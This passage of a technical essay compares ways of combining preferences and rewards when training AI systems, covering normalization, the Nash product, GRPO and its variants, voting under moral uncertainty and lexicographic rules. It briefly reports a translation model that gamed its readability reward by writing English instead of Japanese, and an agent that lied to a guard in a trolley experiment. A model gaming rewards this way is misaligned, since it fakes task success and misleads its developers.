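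In the second population, most of the people who choose $y$ feel strongly about it, so they choose quickly. Echenique and colleagues give each choice a weight based on its response time, with very quick choices counting for much more, and prove that the weighted average equals the average difference in utility. They also show how to estimate $b$ from the response times. In theory, this brings the distortion down to 1, which no method can guarantee from the choices alone when each person makes only one comparison.

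The method assumes that everybody has the same $b$, so everybody needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. A careful annotator who checks every fact would seem to have weak preferences, as would a slow reader or anyone comparing two long answers. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for differences in caution and for time spent on things other than deciding. Annotators who knew that fast answers carried more weight could also gain influence by clicking quickly.

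The researchers tested whether the method could recover the average of 98 people's individual preferences from 13,793 choices between a smaller sum today and \$10 later. They had estimated those individual preferences from all of each person's choices. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, the method scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a Bradley–Terry model. That is a small gain on a task where comparisons already worked well, and choosing between sums of money is much simpler than judging two essays. Standard datasets of chatbot comparisons don't yet include response times, although they would be easy to record.

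### Should developers discard unreliable magnitudes?

Even inaccurate estimates of how much better a response is can be more useful than none. In the example with one improvement worth 100 and two worth 0.2 each, a labeler could be wrong by a factor of three on every amount and still favour the right model, while counting wins favours the wrong one. But if one improvement is worth 1.5 and the other two are worth 1 each, errors of that size could easily reverse the result, and counting wins favours the right model.

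A developer doesn't have to choose between trusting the amounts completely and throwing them away. Let $m$ be the average value of an improvement, and suppose that a labeler's amount $w$ is the true value plus an unrelated random error that averages zero. A standard way to estimate the true value is

$$m+k(w-m),\qquad k=\frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}}+V_{\text{error}}},$$

where $V_{\text{true}}$ is the variance of the true values and $V_{\text{error}}$ is the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, $k$ is 1/2, and with an average of 2, an amount of 10 becomes an estimate of 6. If the amounts are almost all error, $k$ is close to 0, so every improvement gets nearly the same value and the developer is in effect counting wins. Ignoring magnitudes is therefore the right response to noise only when the amounts contain no information about how much improvements differ, and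 Whitfill and Slocum's experiment with three prompts suggests that they do contain some.

Cost is also a weak reason to ignore these amounts. If giving an amount takes 6 to 10 per cent longer, a developer with a fixed budget gets only about 6 to 9 per cent fewer labels. Systematic errors are a more serious problem because they don't average out. If labelers overvalue flattery, for example, collecting more amounts won't correct this, though their comparisons would favour flattery too.

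To calculate $k$, a developer has to know how large the errors are, which means asking some labelers to value the same pair twice, some time apart. Amounts from different people valuing the same pair would also vary, but some of that variation could be real disagreement rather than error. In Whitfill and Slocum's training data, only one labeler judged each pair.

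## Can rewards on different scales be given a common unit?

Even if every labeler could report magnitudes perfectly, a dollar might be worth more to one labeler than to another. Whitfill and Slocum dealt with this by rescaling each labeler's amounts. This is a form of *normalization*, which rescales each source's values by a fixed convention so that we can add them. Normalization is the main alternative to ordinal-only aggregation because it keeps the magnitudes within each source and uses a convention only to set the exchange rate between sources.

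### Weighted sums and range normalization

If we add rescaled values, the result is a weighted sum,

$$W(y)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(y),$$

where $u_i(y)$ is the value of response $y$ to source $i$ and $w_i$ is the source's weight. A developer can choose the weights directly or calculate them from the values. Range normalization sets each source's worst available response at 0 and its best at 1:

$$\frac{u_i(y)-\min u_i}{\max u_i-\min u_i}.$$

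Each source's weight is then 1 divided by the range of its values. In the chatbot example, persons 1 and 2 have a range of 6 and person 3 has a range of 9:

| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | 2.67 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

B wins by 2.67 to 2. Multiplying the values of persons 1 and 2 by ten also multiplies their ranges by ten, so the table stays the same.

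But if the chatbot can give only A or B, A wins by 2 to 1. Person 3's range is still 9, but the range for persons 1 and 2 has shrunk from 6 to 1, so each of their one-point preferences for A now counts as much as person 3's nine-point preference for B. Each of their points now has nine times the weight of one of person 3's, up from 1.5 times when all four responses were available. A developer who thinks that no person's points should have more than three times the weight of another's can reject the result with only A and B.

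The Borda count also picks B from the four responses and A from the two. By Sen's theorem, any method that rescales each person's values separately must depend on the menu in some cases, unless it gives one person all the power. With only two responses, giving everyone's values the same range turns the sum into a majority vote. A developer could keep the ranges from changing with every new menu by calculating them from a fixed set of standard responses, but would still have to choose that set. Hausman's zero-one rule calculates each person's range from everything that person has conceived of.

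Range normalization also hides real differences in how much people care. If person 3 really cared a thousand times less about every response, B would still win by 2.67 to 2, even though the others would lose two points and person 3 would gain less than a hundredth of a point.

### Variance normalization

Range normalization uses only each source's best and worst values to set the scale. Variance normalization uses all of them:

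$$\frac{u_i(y)-\text{mean}(u_i)}{\text{sd}(u_i)},$$

where $\text{sd}$ is the standard deviation. With all four responses, B scores 3.27 and A scores 1.50. With only A and B, A wins again.

The philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that normalizing the variance is the most plausible way to give every person or moral theory an equal say.

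People with an equal say can still gain influence by lying. If person 1 claims that B is worth 0 instead of 5, A wins by 2 to 1.83 under range normalization and by 2.04 to 1.78 under variance normalization. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalization that respects unanimous preferences and avoids dictatorship is immune to lying or independent of irrelevant alternatives. The paper describes an earlier search for a principled method, carried out with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, as in a certain sense a failure.

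There are many other conventions. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes one that rescales each source so that the gap between its best option and its average option is 1. In the chatbot example, this gap before rescaling is 3 for persons 1 and 2 and 6 for person 3. Dividing each person's rewards by their gap gives B a sum of 4.83 and A a sum of 4.

### The product of gains

The Nash product multiplies people's gains instead of adding their values:

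$$\prod_i \big(u_i(y)-d_i\big),$$

where $d_i$ is person $i$'s baseline. Rescaling doesn't affect the product's ranking, and with each person's worst response as the baseline, B wins.

The product depends on where we put the baseline, which serves as each person's zero. Suppose we keep the baseline at 0 for everybody, and person 3 values each response 100 points more than before. A then scores 6 × 6 × 100 = 3,600, and B scores 5 × 5 × 109 = 2,725. Compared with A, B raises the value for person 3 by 9 per cent but lowers it for each of the other two people by a sixth. A has the higher product whenever it leaves person 3 more than about 20.5 points above the baseline. B's sum is always seven points higher than A's.

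The product comes from bargaining theory, where the baseline is what each person gets if they fail to agree. If the chatbot gives D whenever people can't agree, B's gains over D are 5, 5 and 8, and its product is 200. A bargain would exclude A because it would leave person 3 worse off than D. A real chatbot has no obvious equivalent of failing to agree, though a developer could use a refusal to answer as the baseline.

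*Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats the Nash solution as a collective normalization, in which each person's weight can depend on everybody's values. In the example with the worst responses as baselines, we can give each person a weight of 1 divided by their gain from B. The weighted gains then add up to 3 for B and 2.4 for A, so the sum picks the same response as the product.

### Adding rewards after a log-sigmoid transformation

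Developers often train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. If they add the two rewards, a very high score on one can make up for a poor score on the other. To avoid this, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, first turn each reward into a probability. They call a response good on an objective if people would prefer it to some reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of this is $\sigma(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reward of the reference response. They then add the logarithms of these probabilities:

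$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \ln\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgments on different objectives are independent, the product is the chance that the response is good on all of them.

Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on each of two objectives, and another has a 45 per cent chance on one and a 99 per cent chance on the other. Measured from the references, the first response's rewards are 2.2 and 2.2, and the second's are −0.2 and 4.6. Both pairs add up to 4.4, so training on the plain sum treats the responses as equally good. The product of the probabilities is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. If the two started out equally likely, training on the transformed rewards with a standard-strength penalty on drift therefore makes the first response 1.8 times as likely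 as the second.

The transformation also limits the benefit of improving a response that is already good. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes a response about ten times as likely under the untransformed reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one.

This method resembles the Nash product, with probabilities in place of gains. A probability has a true zero, but its value depends on the reference response, so the references act as weights. If a developer chooses a weaker reference for helpfulness, most responses soon beat it easily, and training concentrates on harmlessness. Because the probabilities come from annotators' choices, a danger that annotators rarely notice will barely reduce a response's score.

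Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, using conversations collected by Anthropic. They counted a response as a success if it beat the starting model's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed rewards produced more successes than the best weighted sum of the untransformed ones, both in RLHF and when they sampled up to 191 responses and kept the best. The model also relied less on shortcuts, such as telling people to consult a professional.

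This measure of success favours their method because it requires a response to do well on both objectives, which the transformation is designed to achieve. A developer who would accept a little less harmlessness for much more helpfulness would need a different test. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the responses. For a single objective, subtracting the reference reward made no difference by itself, and using the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made the results worse.

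### Standardizing rewards within a group of responses

Variance normalization is also part of a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. GRPO turns each reward $r_j$ into an *advantage*,

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

and training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

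This gives every prompt's rewards the same spread, however much is at stake. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has two responses, only the sign of their reward difference affects the advantages. Rewards of 0 and 100 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 0.2, so avoiding a dangerous medical error has no more effect on training than improving the style of a poem. GRPO therefore uses only ordinal comparisons for groups of two, even if the developer collected exact magnitudes. Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1, 0 and 1, while rewards of 0, 1 and 5 become −0.76, −0.38 and 1.13.

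Dividing by the standard deviation helps with the slow learning that Razin and colleagues found when reward variance is low, but it also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that rises a hundredfold when reward variance falls by a factor of a hundred, other things being equal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a system that recommends lists of items and gets a higher reward when more people name an item on its list. In what the paper calls a worst case, only one list in the group contains an item that anyone named, and that list can get the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named the item or all 40 did.

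Developers usually combine several rewards by adding them and then standardizing the total, which gives the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward with the highest variance then dominates the advantage. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardizing each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

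Researchers trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With ordinary GRPO, one model learned to raise its readability score by writing simple English instead of Japanese. In five tests across Japanese and Chinese, models trained with each reward standardized separately beat the starting model 68 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 33 to 66 per cent for ordinary GRPO. Another language model judged these comparisons.

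*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also standardizes each reward separately, then standardizes the total across the batch of prompts. Suppose a response can earn one point for correctness and one for format. In a group of two, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better response scores one point higher or two. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 if it scores higher on one reward and 1.41 if it scores higher on both.

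GDPO can still miss differences. In another of their examples, three responses get 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives nonzero advantages here, but this is true only of the advantages for each separate reward, which cancel exactly when added together.

They tested both methods on mathematics problems, with three models and five benchmarks. Models trained with GDPO broke the length limit less often in all 15 comparisons. They were more accurate in ten and less accurate in four, a less consistent improvement than the paper's summary suggests. Standardizing the rewards separately also did not always let the developers control priorities. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often a model exceeded the limit, because keeping answers short was much easier than getting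 them right.

When each reward is standardized separately, the exchange rate between them depends on which responses the policy happens to generate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that if $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group pass a test, the standard deviation of their 0-or-1 rewards is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Suppose a group of 16 includes one response that is correct but too long and another that is short enough but wrong. If only one of the 16 is correct and eight are short enough, being correct adds 4.1 to a response's total and being short enough adds 2, so the correct response gets the higher total. If eight are correct and only one is short enough, the wrong response gets the higher total. Range normalization would give the two responses equal totals in both cases.

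Rewards with equal variance can still have unequal influence when they overlap. If two of three rewards always agree and the third is unrelated, Ichihara and colleagues' formula gives each matching reward a correlation of 0.89 with the total, and the third a correlation of 0.45. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between rewards, but when developers combine it with GDPO, it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor, which leaves the exchange rate between rewards unchanged. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) instead changes the weights during training to favour objectives the model hasn't yet mastered.

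Even when one objective gets more weight, the others can outweigh it. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) uses GDPO as a baseline for training agents that care for people with dementia. Safety violations can get large advantages because the safety reward varies little, but safety is only one of five rewards in the sum.

### Agents that are uncertain between moral theories

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) trains agents to act under uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Each theory $i$ assigns values $W_i$ to the agent's actions, and the designer gives the theory a credence $C_i$, the probability that it is right. If these values shared a unit, the agent could maximize $\sum_i C_iW_i$.

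Their experiments use versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent flips a switch, which sends it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everybody who comes to harm, and the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes:

| | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

With five people on the track and equal credences, flipping the switch totals −2 and doing nothing totals −5, so the agent flips it. If we write deontology's −1 as −10, the totals become −11 and −5, and the agent does nothing. The deontological theory doesn't determine which number to use.

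Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want each theory's influence to depend on the agent's credence in it, not on its scale. In one of their methods, Nash voting, every theory has the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The agent weights the votes by credence, and each theory's voting strategy is learned in competition with the others. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium and doesn't use the Nash product.

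Their other method, variance voting, picks the action with the highest

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sqrt{V_i}}.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected value, according to theory $i$, of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of $Q_i$ over the available actions. $V_i$ is the variance of $Q_i$ across actions, averaged over all the situations the agent may face. Multiplying deontology's values by ten does not change this sum.

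In the basic trolley problem, Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, however many people were on the track, because each theory had only one decision to influence and used its whole budget on it. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes in the second, the theories saved some votes if the first was less important.

Variance voting responded to the stakes even in a single problem, because it uses the same $V_i$ for every value of $X$. In a simplified version, for example, the agent has only the two actions in the table, and $X$ is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. With equal credences, the agent flips the switch if $X$ is above about 6.2.

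The researchers then added a compromise. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing:

| | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting essentially never diverted the trolley, because the theory with more credence could determine the outcome in favour of its top-ranked action. Variance voting chose to divert when the credences were similar. If $X$ is 5 and we calculate the variance from this table alone, diverting scores 0.39 and the other two actions score −0.20 each. The Borda count gives all three actions the same score, because it doesn't take into account that diverting is close to the best option under both theories.

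Variance voting did badly when the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Doomsday is never the best option under either theory, but adding it greatly increases the variance of the utilitarian values. In our simplified version, the agent would now flip the switch only if more than about 32 people were on the track. In the experiment, adding doomsday also changed many decisions from flipping the switch to doing nothing, but it did not affect Nash voting.

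In a fourth version, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. When the researchers estimated each theory's $Q_i$ as if that theory would control the agent's later actions, the agent sometimes lied and then didn't push, which is worse under both theories than an available alternative. Estimating $Q_i$ from what the agent would actually do removed this problem. The experiments illustrate how the methods behave but are not strong evidence of their reliability, because the researchers trained each version only once and, when training was unstable, used their judgment to choose which results to show.

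### Theories that only rank, and choices made in sequence

Some moral theories may not provide magnitudes. In a passage quoted in *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill argues that the right method depends on the information each theory supplies, and he recommends the Borda count when theories only rank options. The Borda count treats every step in a ranking as equal, which a theory without magnitudes gives us no reason to do. *Moral Uncertainty*, his 2020 book with co-authors, has separate chapters on theories that only rank options and on variance voting for theories with magnitudes.

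The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects to both methods. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalization and the Borda count can recommend a series of choices that every theory considers worse than the opposite choices. Suppose three equally credible theories evaluate three proposals, and rejecting a proposal is worth 0:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
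|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first proposal | +1 | +1 | −10 |
| Accept the second proposal | +1 | −10 | +1 |
| Accept the third proposal | −10 | +1 | +1 |
| Accept all three | −8 | −8 | −8 |

If we normalize each decision separately, every proposal passes by two votes to one, and all three theories end up worse off by 8. If we use one scale for each theory across all three decisions, every proposal fails. Ecoffet and Lehman's averaged variance provides such a scale, but the designer has to anticipate which situations the agent will face.

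### Is a conventional unit more arbitrary than discarding magnitudes?

Aggregation that discards magnitudes still needs an exchange rate. A majority vote sets one by convention when it gives each person's preference between two responses the same weight, and the Borda count does so when it gives each step in a ranking the same weight. If we trust the magnitudes within each source, normalization is less arbitrary than the Borda count. Both need a convention for the exchange rate, but the Borda count also replaces the gaps we know about with equal steps, which can lead to a bad choice, as in the trolley problem with a compromise.

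The case for ranks is stronger when a source's magnitudes are unreliable. If a designer wrote −3,000 for doomsday instead of −300, variance voting would cut utilitarianism's influence on the other choices to about a tenth, while the Borda count would not change.

Neither approach can show that one source has more at stake overall than another. A developer should check the exchange rate that a convention implies against any evidence about this, even a rough limit on how much more one person's points can count than another's. When A and B are the only options, that check would rule out the ninefold weight that makes A win.

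## Can objectives be combined without trading them off?

Normalization sets an exchange rate between sources by convention. A developer who thinks safety and helpfulness have no common unit may reject every such convention and want a rule that never trades one for the other. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning study such rules. They give the agent a separate reward for each objective, so each policy has a list of expected returns, one for each objective.

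This can look like a case for ordinal-only aggregation, because points of safety may seem useless if we can't compare them with points of helpfulness. Whether it is one depends on the comparisons each rule needs. Suppose that a developer can choose between four policies with these expected returns:

| Policy | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 9.0 | 2 |
| Balanced | 8.9 | 8 |
| Eager | 6.0 | 9 |
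| Weak | 5.0 | 7 |

### Dominance, priority, thresholds and maximin

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Balanced and Eager both dominate Weak. We can see this without comparing safety with helpfulness, but we can't rank the other three policies this way, because none of them dominates another. Neuvonen, in *Supporting strategy selection in multiobjective decision problems under uncertainty and hidden requirements*, notes that the number of undominated options is often very large. Adding objectives makes this worse. If a separate coin toss decided which of two policies was better on each objective, one would dominate the other half the time with two objectives, but only one time in 512 with ten.

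*Strict priority*, or lexicographic order, maximizes the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If safety comes first, the developer must choose Cautious, which gives up six points of helpfulness for a tenth of a point of safety. As *Multi-objective optimization* (2022) explains, the other objectives don't affect the choice once a single option is best on the top objective. Strict priority therefore needs no exchange rate, but it makes safety a dictator in Arrow's sense.

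Exact ties are rare, so helpfulness would almost never matter. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows some slack. The developer keeps every policy whose safety is within a chosen distance of the best, then picks the most helpful of those. With a slack of 0.2, the developer keeps both Cautious and Balanced, then picks Balanced. But the developer has to decide how large a loss of safety is negligible, which requires measuring the size of differences in safety.

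A *threshold* rule sets a minimum for one objective and maximizes another. If safety must be at least 8, the rule picks Balanced, and if 6 is enough, it picks Eager. When outcomes are certain, the developer would only need to mark the lowest acceptable point in the safety ranking. When they are uncertain, a threshold on average safety requires magnitudes as well as a ranking.

*Maximin* ranks policies by their lowest score, like leximin but without its tie-breaks. *Leximin Approximation* (2023) defines leximin by sorting each option's values from smallest to largest. Sorting them makes sense only if a 6 for safety and a 6 for helpfulness represent the same level. In the table, maximin picks Balanced, whose lowest score is 8. If we multiply every helpfulness score by ten, safety is always the lower score and Cautious wins. If we divide them by ten instead, helpfulness is always lower and Eager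 wins. So someone who thinks the objectives can't be compared shouldn't use maximin.

### Expected returns already contain magnitudes

Of these rules, strict priority uses numbers least while still reaching a decision. But in reinforcement learning it compares expected returns. Suppose one policy always scores 5 for safety, while another scores 9 half the time and 0 the other half. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so strict priority selects the steady policy. Squaring every safety score leaves the outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 25 and 40.5, so strict priority now selects the risky policy.

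Changing the scores while keeping their order can also affect whether a policy's average meets a threshold. A policy that scores 10 in 85 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest averages 8.5, which is below a threshold of 9. If we square the scores and the threshold, the policy averages 85 and passes the new threshold of 81.

Strict priority uses only each objective's ranking of policies, so it is ordinal-only in the same sense as Alamdari and colleagues' voting rules. But as with those rules, ranking the policies usually requires magnitudes. The order of the safety outcomes is enough to rank two policies only if one is at least as likely as the other to reach each level of safety.

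### Why one reward can't express these rules

Even a carefully designed single reward can almost never reproduce such a rule if the reward depends only on the current state and action (a "Markovian" reward). Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, where the reward must rank all policies exactly as the rule does. They show that if any Markovian reward does so, a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards will also work. A rule that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum therefore can't be written as a single Markovian reward.

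We can see why with an agent that acts once. Action $a$ earns a point on the first objective, $b$ earns a point on the second, and $c$ earns nothing. Under strict priority, any nonzero chance of $a$ beats the certainty of $b$. Suppose the single reward is 0 for $c$, 1 for $b$ and 1,000 for $a$. A one in 2,000 chance of $a$, with $c$ otherwise, is then worth 0.5, which is less than $b$. A higher reward for $a$ fails in the same way when the chance of $a$ is small enough. Strict priority therefore violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

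Maximin fails for a different reason. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between $a$ and $b$, it averages half a point on each objective, so its lower average is 0.5. Choosing either action with certainty gives a lower average of 0. Maximin therefore ranks the coin toss above both actions, but under a single reward the toss can't be worth more than the better action.

Skalse and Abate prove similar results for maximizing one objective subject to a threshold on another, and for counting how many thresholds a policy meets. The exceptions are cases with nothing to combine, such as when one objective always has the lowest return or every policy meets the threshold.

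Requiring the reward to rank every policy correctly is demanding. A developer may only need one particular policy to come out best, and some reward will achieve that if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In our example, a reward of 1,000 for $a$ would be enough if the agent never faced a chance of $a$ below one in a hundred. Skalse and Abate reply that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the others correctly. Their reply seems right to me in practice, since the developer would also have to know in advance how small the chance of $a$ could get.

 

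Nor does the theorem make these rules unlearnable. Skalse and Abate point to specialized algorithms, and they suggest a general approach for smooth rules. If a rule scores a policy by some function $U$ of its expected returns $J_1,\dots,J_k$, training can follow the gradient

$$\nabla U=\sum_i \frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla J_i.$$

This is a weighted sum whose weights change with the returns. For example, $U=-e^{-J_1}-e^{-J_2}$ gives extra weight to the lower return. If the returns are 1 and 3, the weights are 0.37 and 0.05, so a small gain on the first objective counts 7.4 times as much as an equal gain on the second. No fixed weights can express this rule, but it still sets an exchange rate between the objectives at every step of training.

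Strict priority isn't smooth, which makes it harder to train agents to follow it. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that the few earlier methods that addressed it directly were heuristics without guarantees, and that agents trained with them sometimes failed to reach their goal. The usual guarantees rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's value into the immediate reward and the value of what follows, but that equation doesn't apply to strict priority.

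### Objectives with different time preferences

Even a plain sum can be impossible to write as a single reward if the objectives discount the future differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. Work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

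| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that each objective and the combined preference satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the combined preference is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is then a weighted sum. Pitis also requires the agent to want tomorrow what it plans today. In the example, the agent's plan today gives tomorrow's play a weight of 0.5 and tomorrow's work a weight of 0.9. Tomorrow, an agent with fixed weights will count them equally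 again. With fixed weights, today's plan and tomorrow's preferences can agree only if the discount factors are the same.

The agent can solve this by remembering how far each objective's weight has shrunk. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing for one more day before starting work is worth 2.68, and starting work immediately is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective, but the combined reward now depends on the past. The first day's preferences also govern every later day, so Pitis suggests letting their influence fade slowly.

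None of this is a reason to prefer rankings to magnitudes. Pitis's solution is still a weighted sum, and he thinks his results justify ordinary weighted sums when all the objectives have the same time preference.

### The case for vector rewards

In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that maximizing a single reward could account for intelligence in general, and that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, object that the best compromise may be a policy that no set of weights would select. Suppose three policies have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy always scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so the third is never selected.

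This example is weaker if the agent may choose at random. Tossing a coin between the lopsided policies gives an average of 5 on each objective, which beats the even policy on both. The even policy is a better compromise only if the developer wants every episode to be balanced, not just the averages. Vamplew and colleagues draw this distinction themselves. The coin toss scores 5 if we take the lower of the two averages, but 0 if we take the lower score in each episode and then average.

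They also give practical arguments for vector rewards. If an agent must keep its total on one objective above a threshold, nobody can tell whether it has succeeded until the episode ends. A single reward would have to be zero until then, which makes learning slow, whereas a vector reward gives feedback on each objective at every step. With vector rewards, an agent can also learn many policies at once, each suited to a different way of weighing the objectives, and switch between them when people's values change. An agent trained on one combined reward would have to learn a new policy. However, vector rewards require more computation, and the algorithms for them are less mature.

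Silver and his co-authors argued that a solution to the general problem of maximizing reward would cover special cases such as multiple objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that having one objective is a special case of having several. In the forum discussion of their post, one commenter asked what multi-objective learning offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. Another agreed with Vamplew and colleagues' criticism but wanted to rely less on maximizing rewards in general.

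Splitting the reward doesn't settle how to weigh the parts, so the commenter who asked about channels has a point. In Vamplew and colleagues' proposal, the agent also receives a utility function that turns its list of returns into one number. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes several such functions, including weighted sums, the Nash product and a function that sorts people's utilities and gives the lowest ones the most weight. All of them use magnitudes. The advantage of vector rewards is that the trade-off can be chosen later and changed.

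### Tests of soft maximin

Some utility functions lie between a sum and maximin. Researchers have tested one called SFELLA, which converts each objective's value $x$ to $\ln(x+1)$ if $x$ is positive and to $1-e^{-x}$ otherwise, and then adds the results. An objective that rises from 0 to 3 adds 1.4 to the total, while one that falls from 0 to −3 subtracts 19. To make up for that fall, another objective would have to rise from 0 to nearly 200 million. The function therefore needs a meaningful zero for each objective as well as a common unit.

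The researchers compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with a form of strict priority that puts avoiding side effects first, up to a threshold. The agents learned four tasks in small grid worlds, with one reward for completing the task and another for avoiding side effects. A separate performance measure, which the agents never received, gave these average scores after training:

| Task | Sum | SFELLA | Priority with a threshold |
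|---|---|---|---|
| Carry bottles that can break | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Carry unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Go through doors and close them | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Move a box without trapping it | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

SFELLA did better than the threshold method while the agents were still learning to carry breakable bottles, averaging 6.5 against 1.8. The researchers attribute this to the threshold method mostly ignoring the task until it had learned to avoid side effects. On the box task, SFELLA did much worse during learning too.

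They also multiplied each reward by factors from 0.01 to 100. When they multiplied the side-effect reward by ten, SFELLA's final score on the box task rose from 4.4 to 40, so its poor result there depended on the exchange rate. The threshold method's final scores hardly changed when they rescaled the task reward. But when they divided the side-effect reward by a hundred, the method's score fell from 40 to −4 on the box task and from 43 to 25 on the doors task, because they had tuned the threshold to the original scale. We should expect this, since the method needs no exchange rate between objectives but does need magnitudes within the objective it puts first.

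### Helpfulness and harmlessness in language models

Developers of language models typically trade objectives off by adding the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness with fixed weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preference Orchestrator* that users struggle to choose good weights, for example when they want advice on a sensitive political topic, so their method trains a small network to choose the weights for each prompt.

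The network learns from responses that people preferred. Each objective's reward model scores the preferred response, and the objective's weight is proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is that score and $\tau$ is a constant. The idea is that the right balance for a prompt can be inferred from the response people preferred. With $\tau=1$, scores of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness produce weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

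If we add 3 to every harmlessness score, the weights become 0.12 and 0.88. This shift changes none of the gaps between responses, so a reward model fitted to comparisons could equally have produced the higher scores. The method relies on comparing score levels between objectives, but the data don't contain that information. A high harmlessness score may also mean only that the prompt was innocuous, in which case harmlessness needs little weight. Liu and colleagues report that their method beats existing ones on summarization, question answering and mathematical reasoning. It may well be useful, but it doesn't find how much of one objective people would give up for another.

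Another approach lets the user, instead of the developer, set the exchange rate between objectives. Vamplew and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes one copy of a model for each objective and then blends the copies' parameters in proportions that suit the desired trade-off. Whoever sets the proportions still has to decide how much harmlessness is worth.

### What a missing common unit justifies

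If safety and helpfulness have no common unit, a developer shouldn't add them together. The lack of a common unit rules out comparisons between objectives, as it does between people, but it gives no reason to discard the magnitudes within each objective. Strict priority is the rule that best respects this restriction while still choosing a policy, and it relies on those magnitudes whenever outcomes are uncertain.

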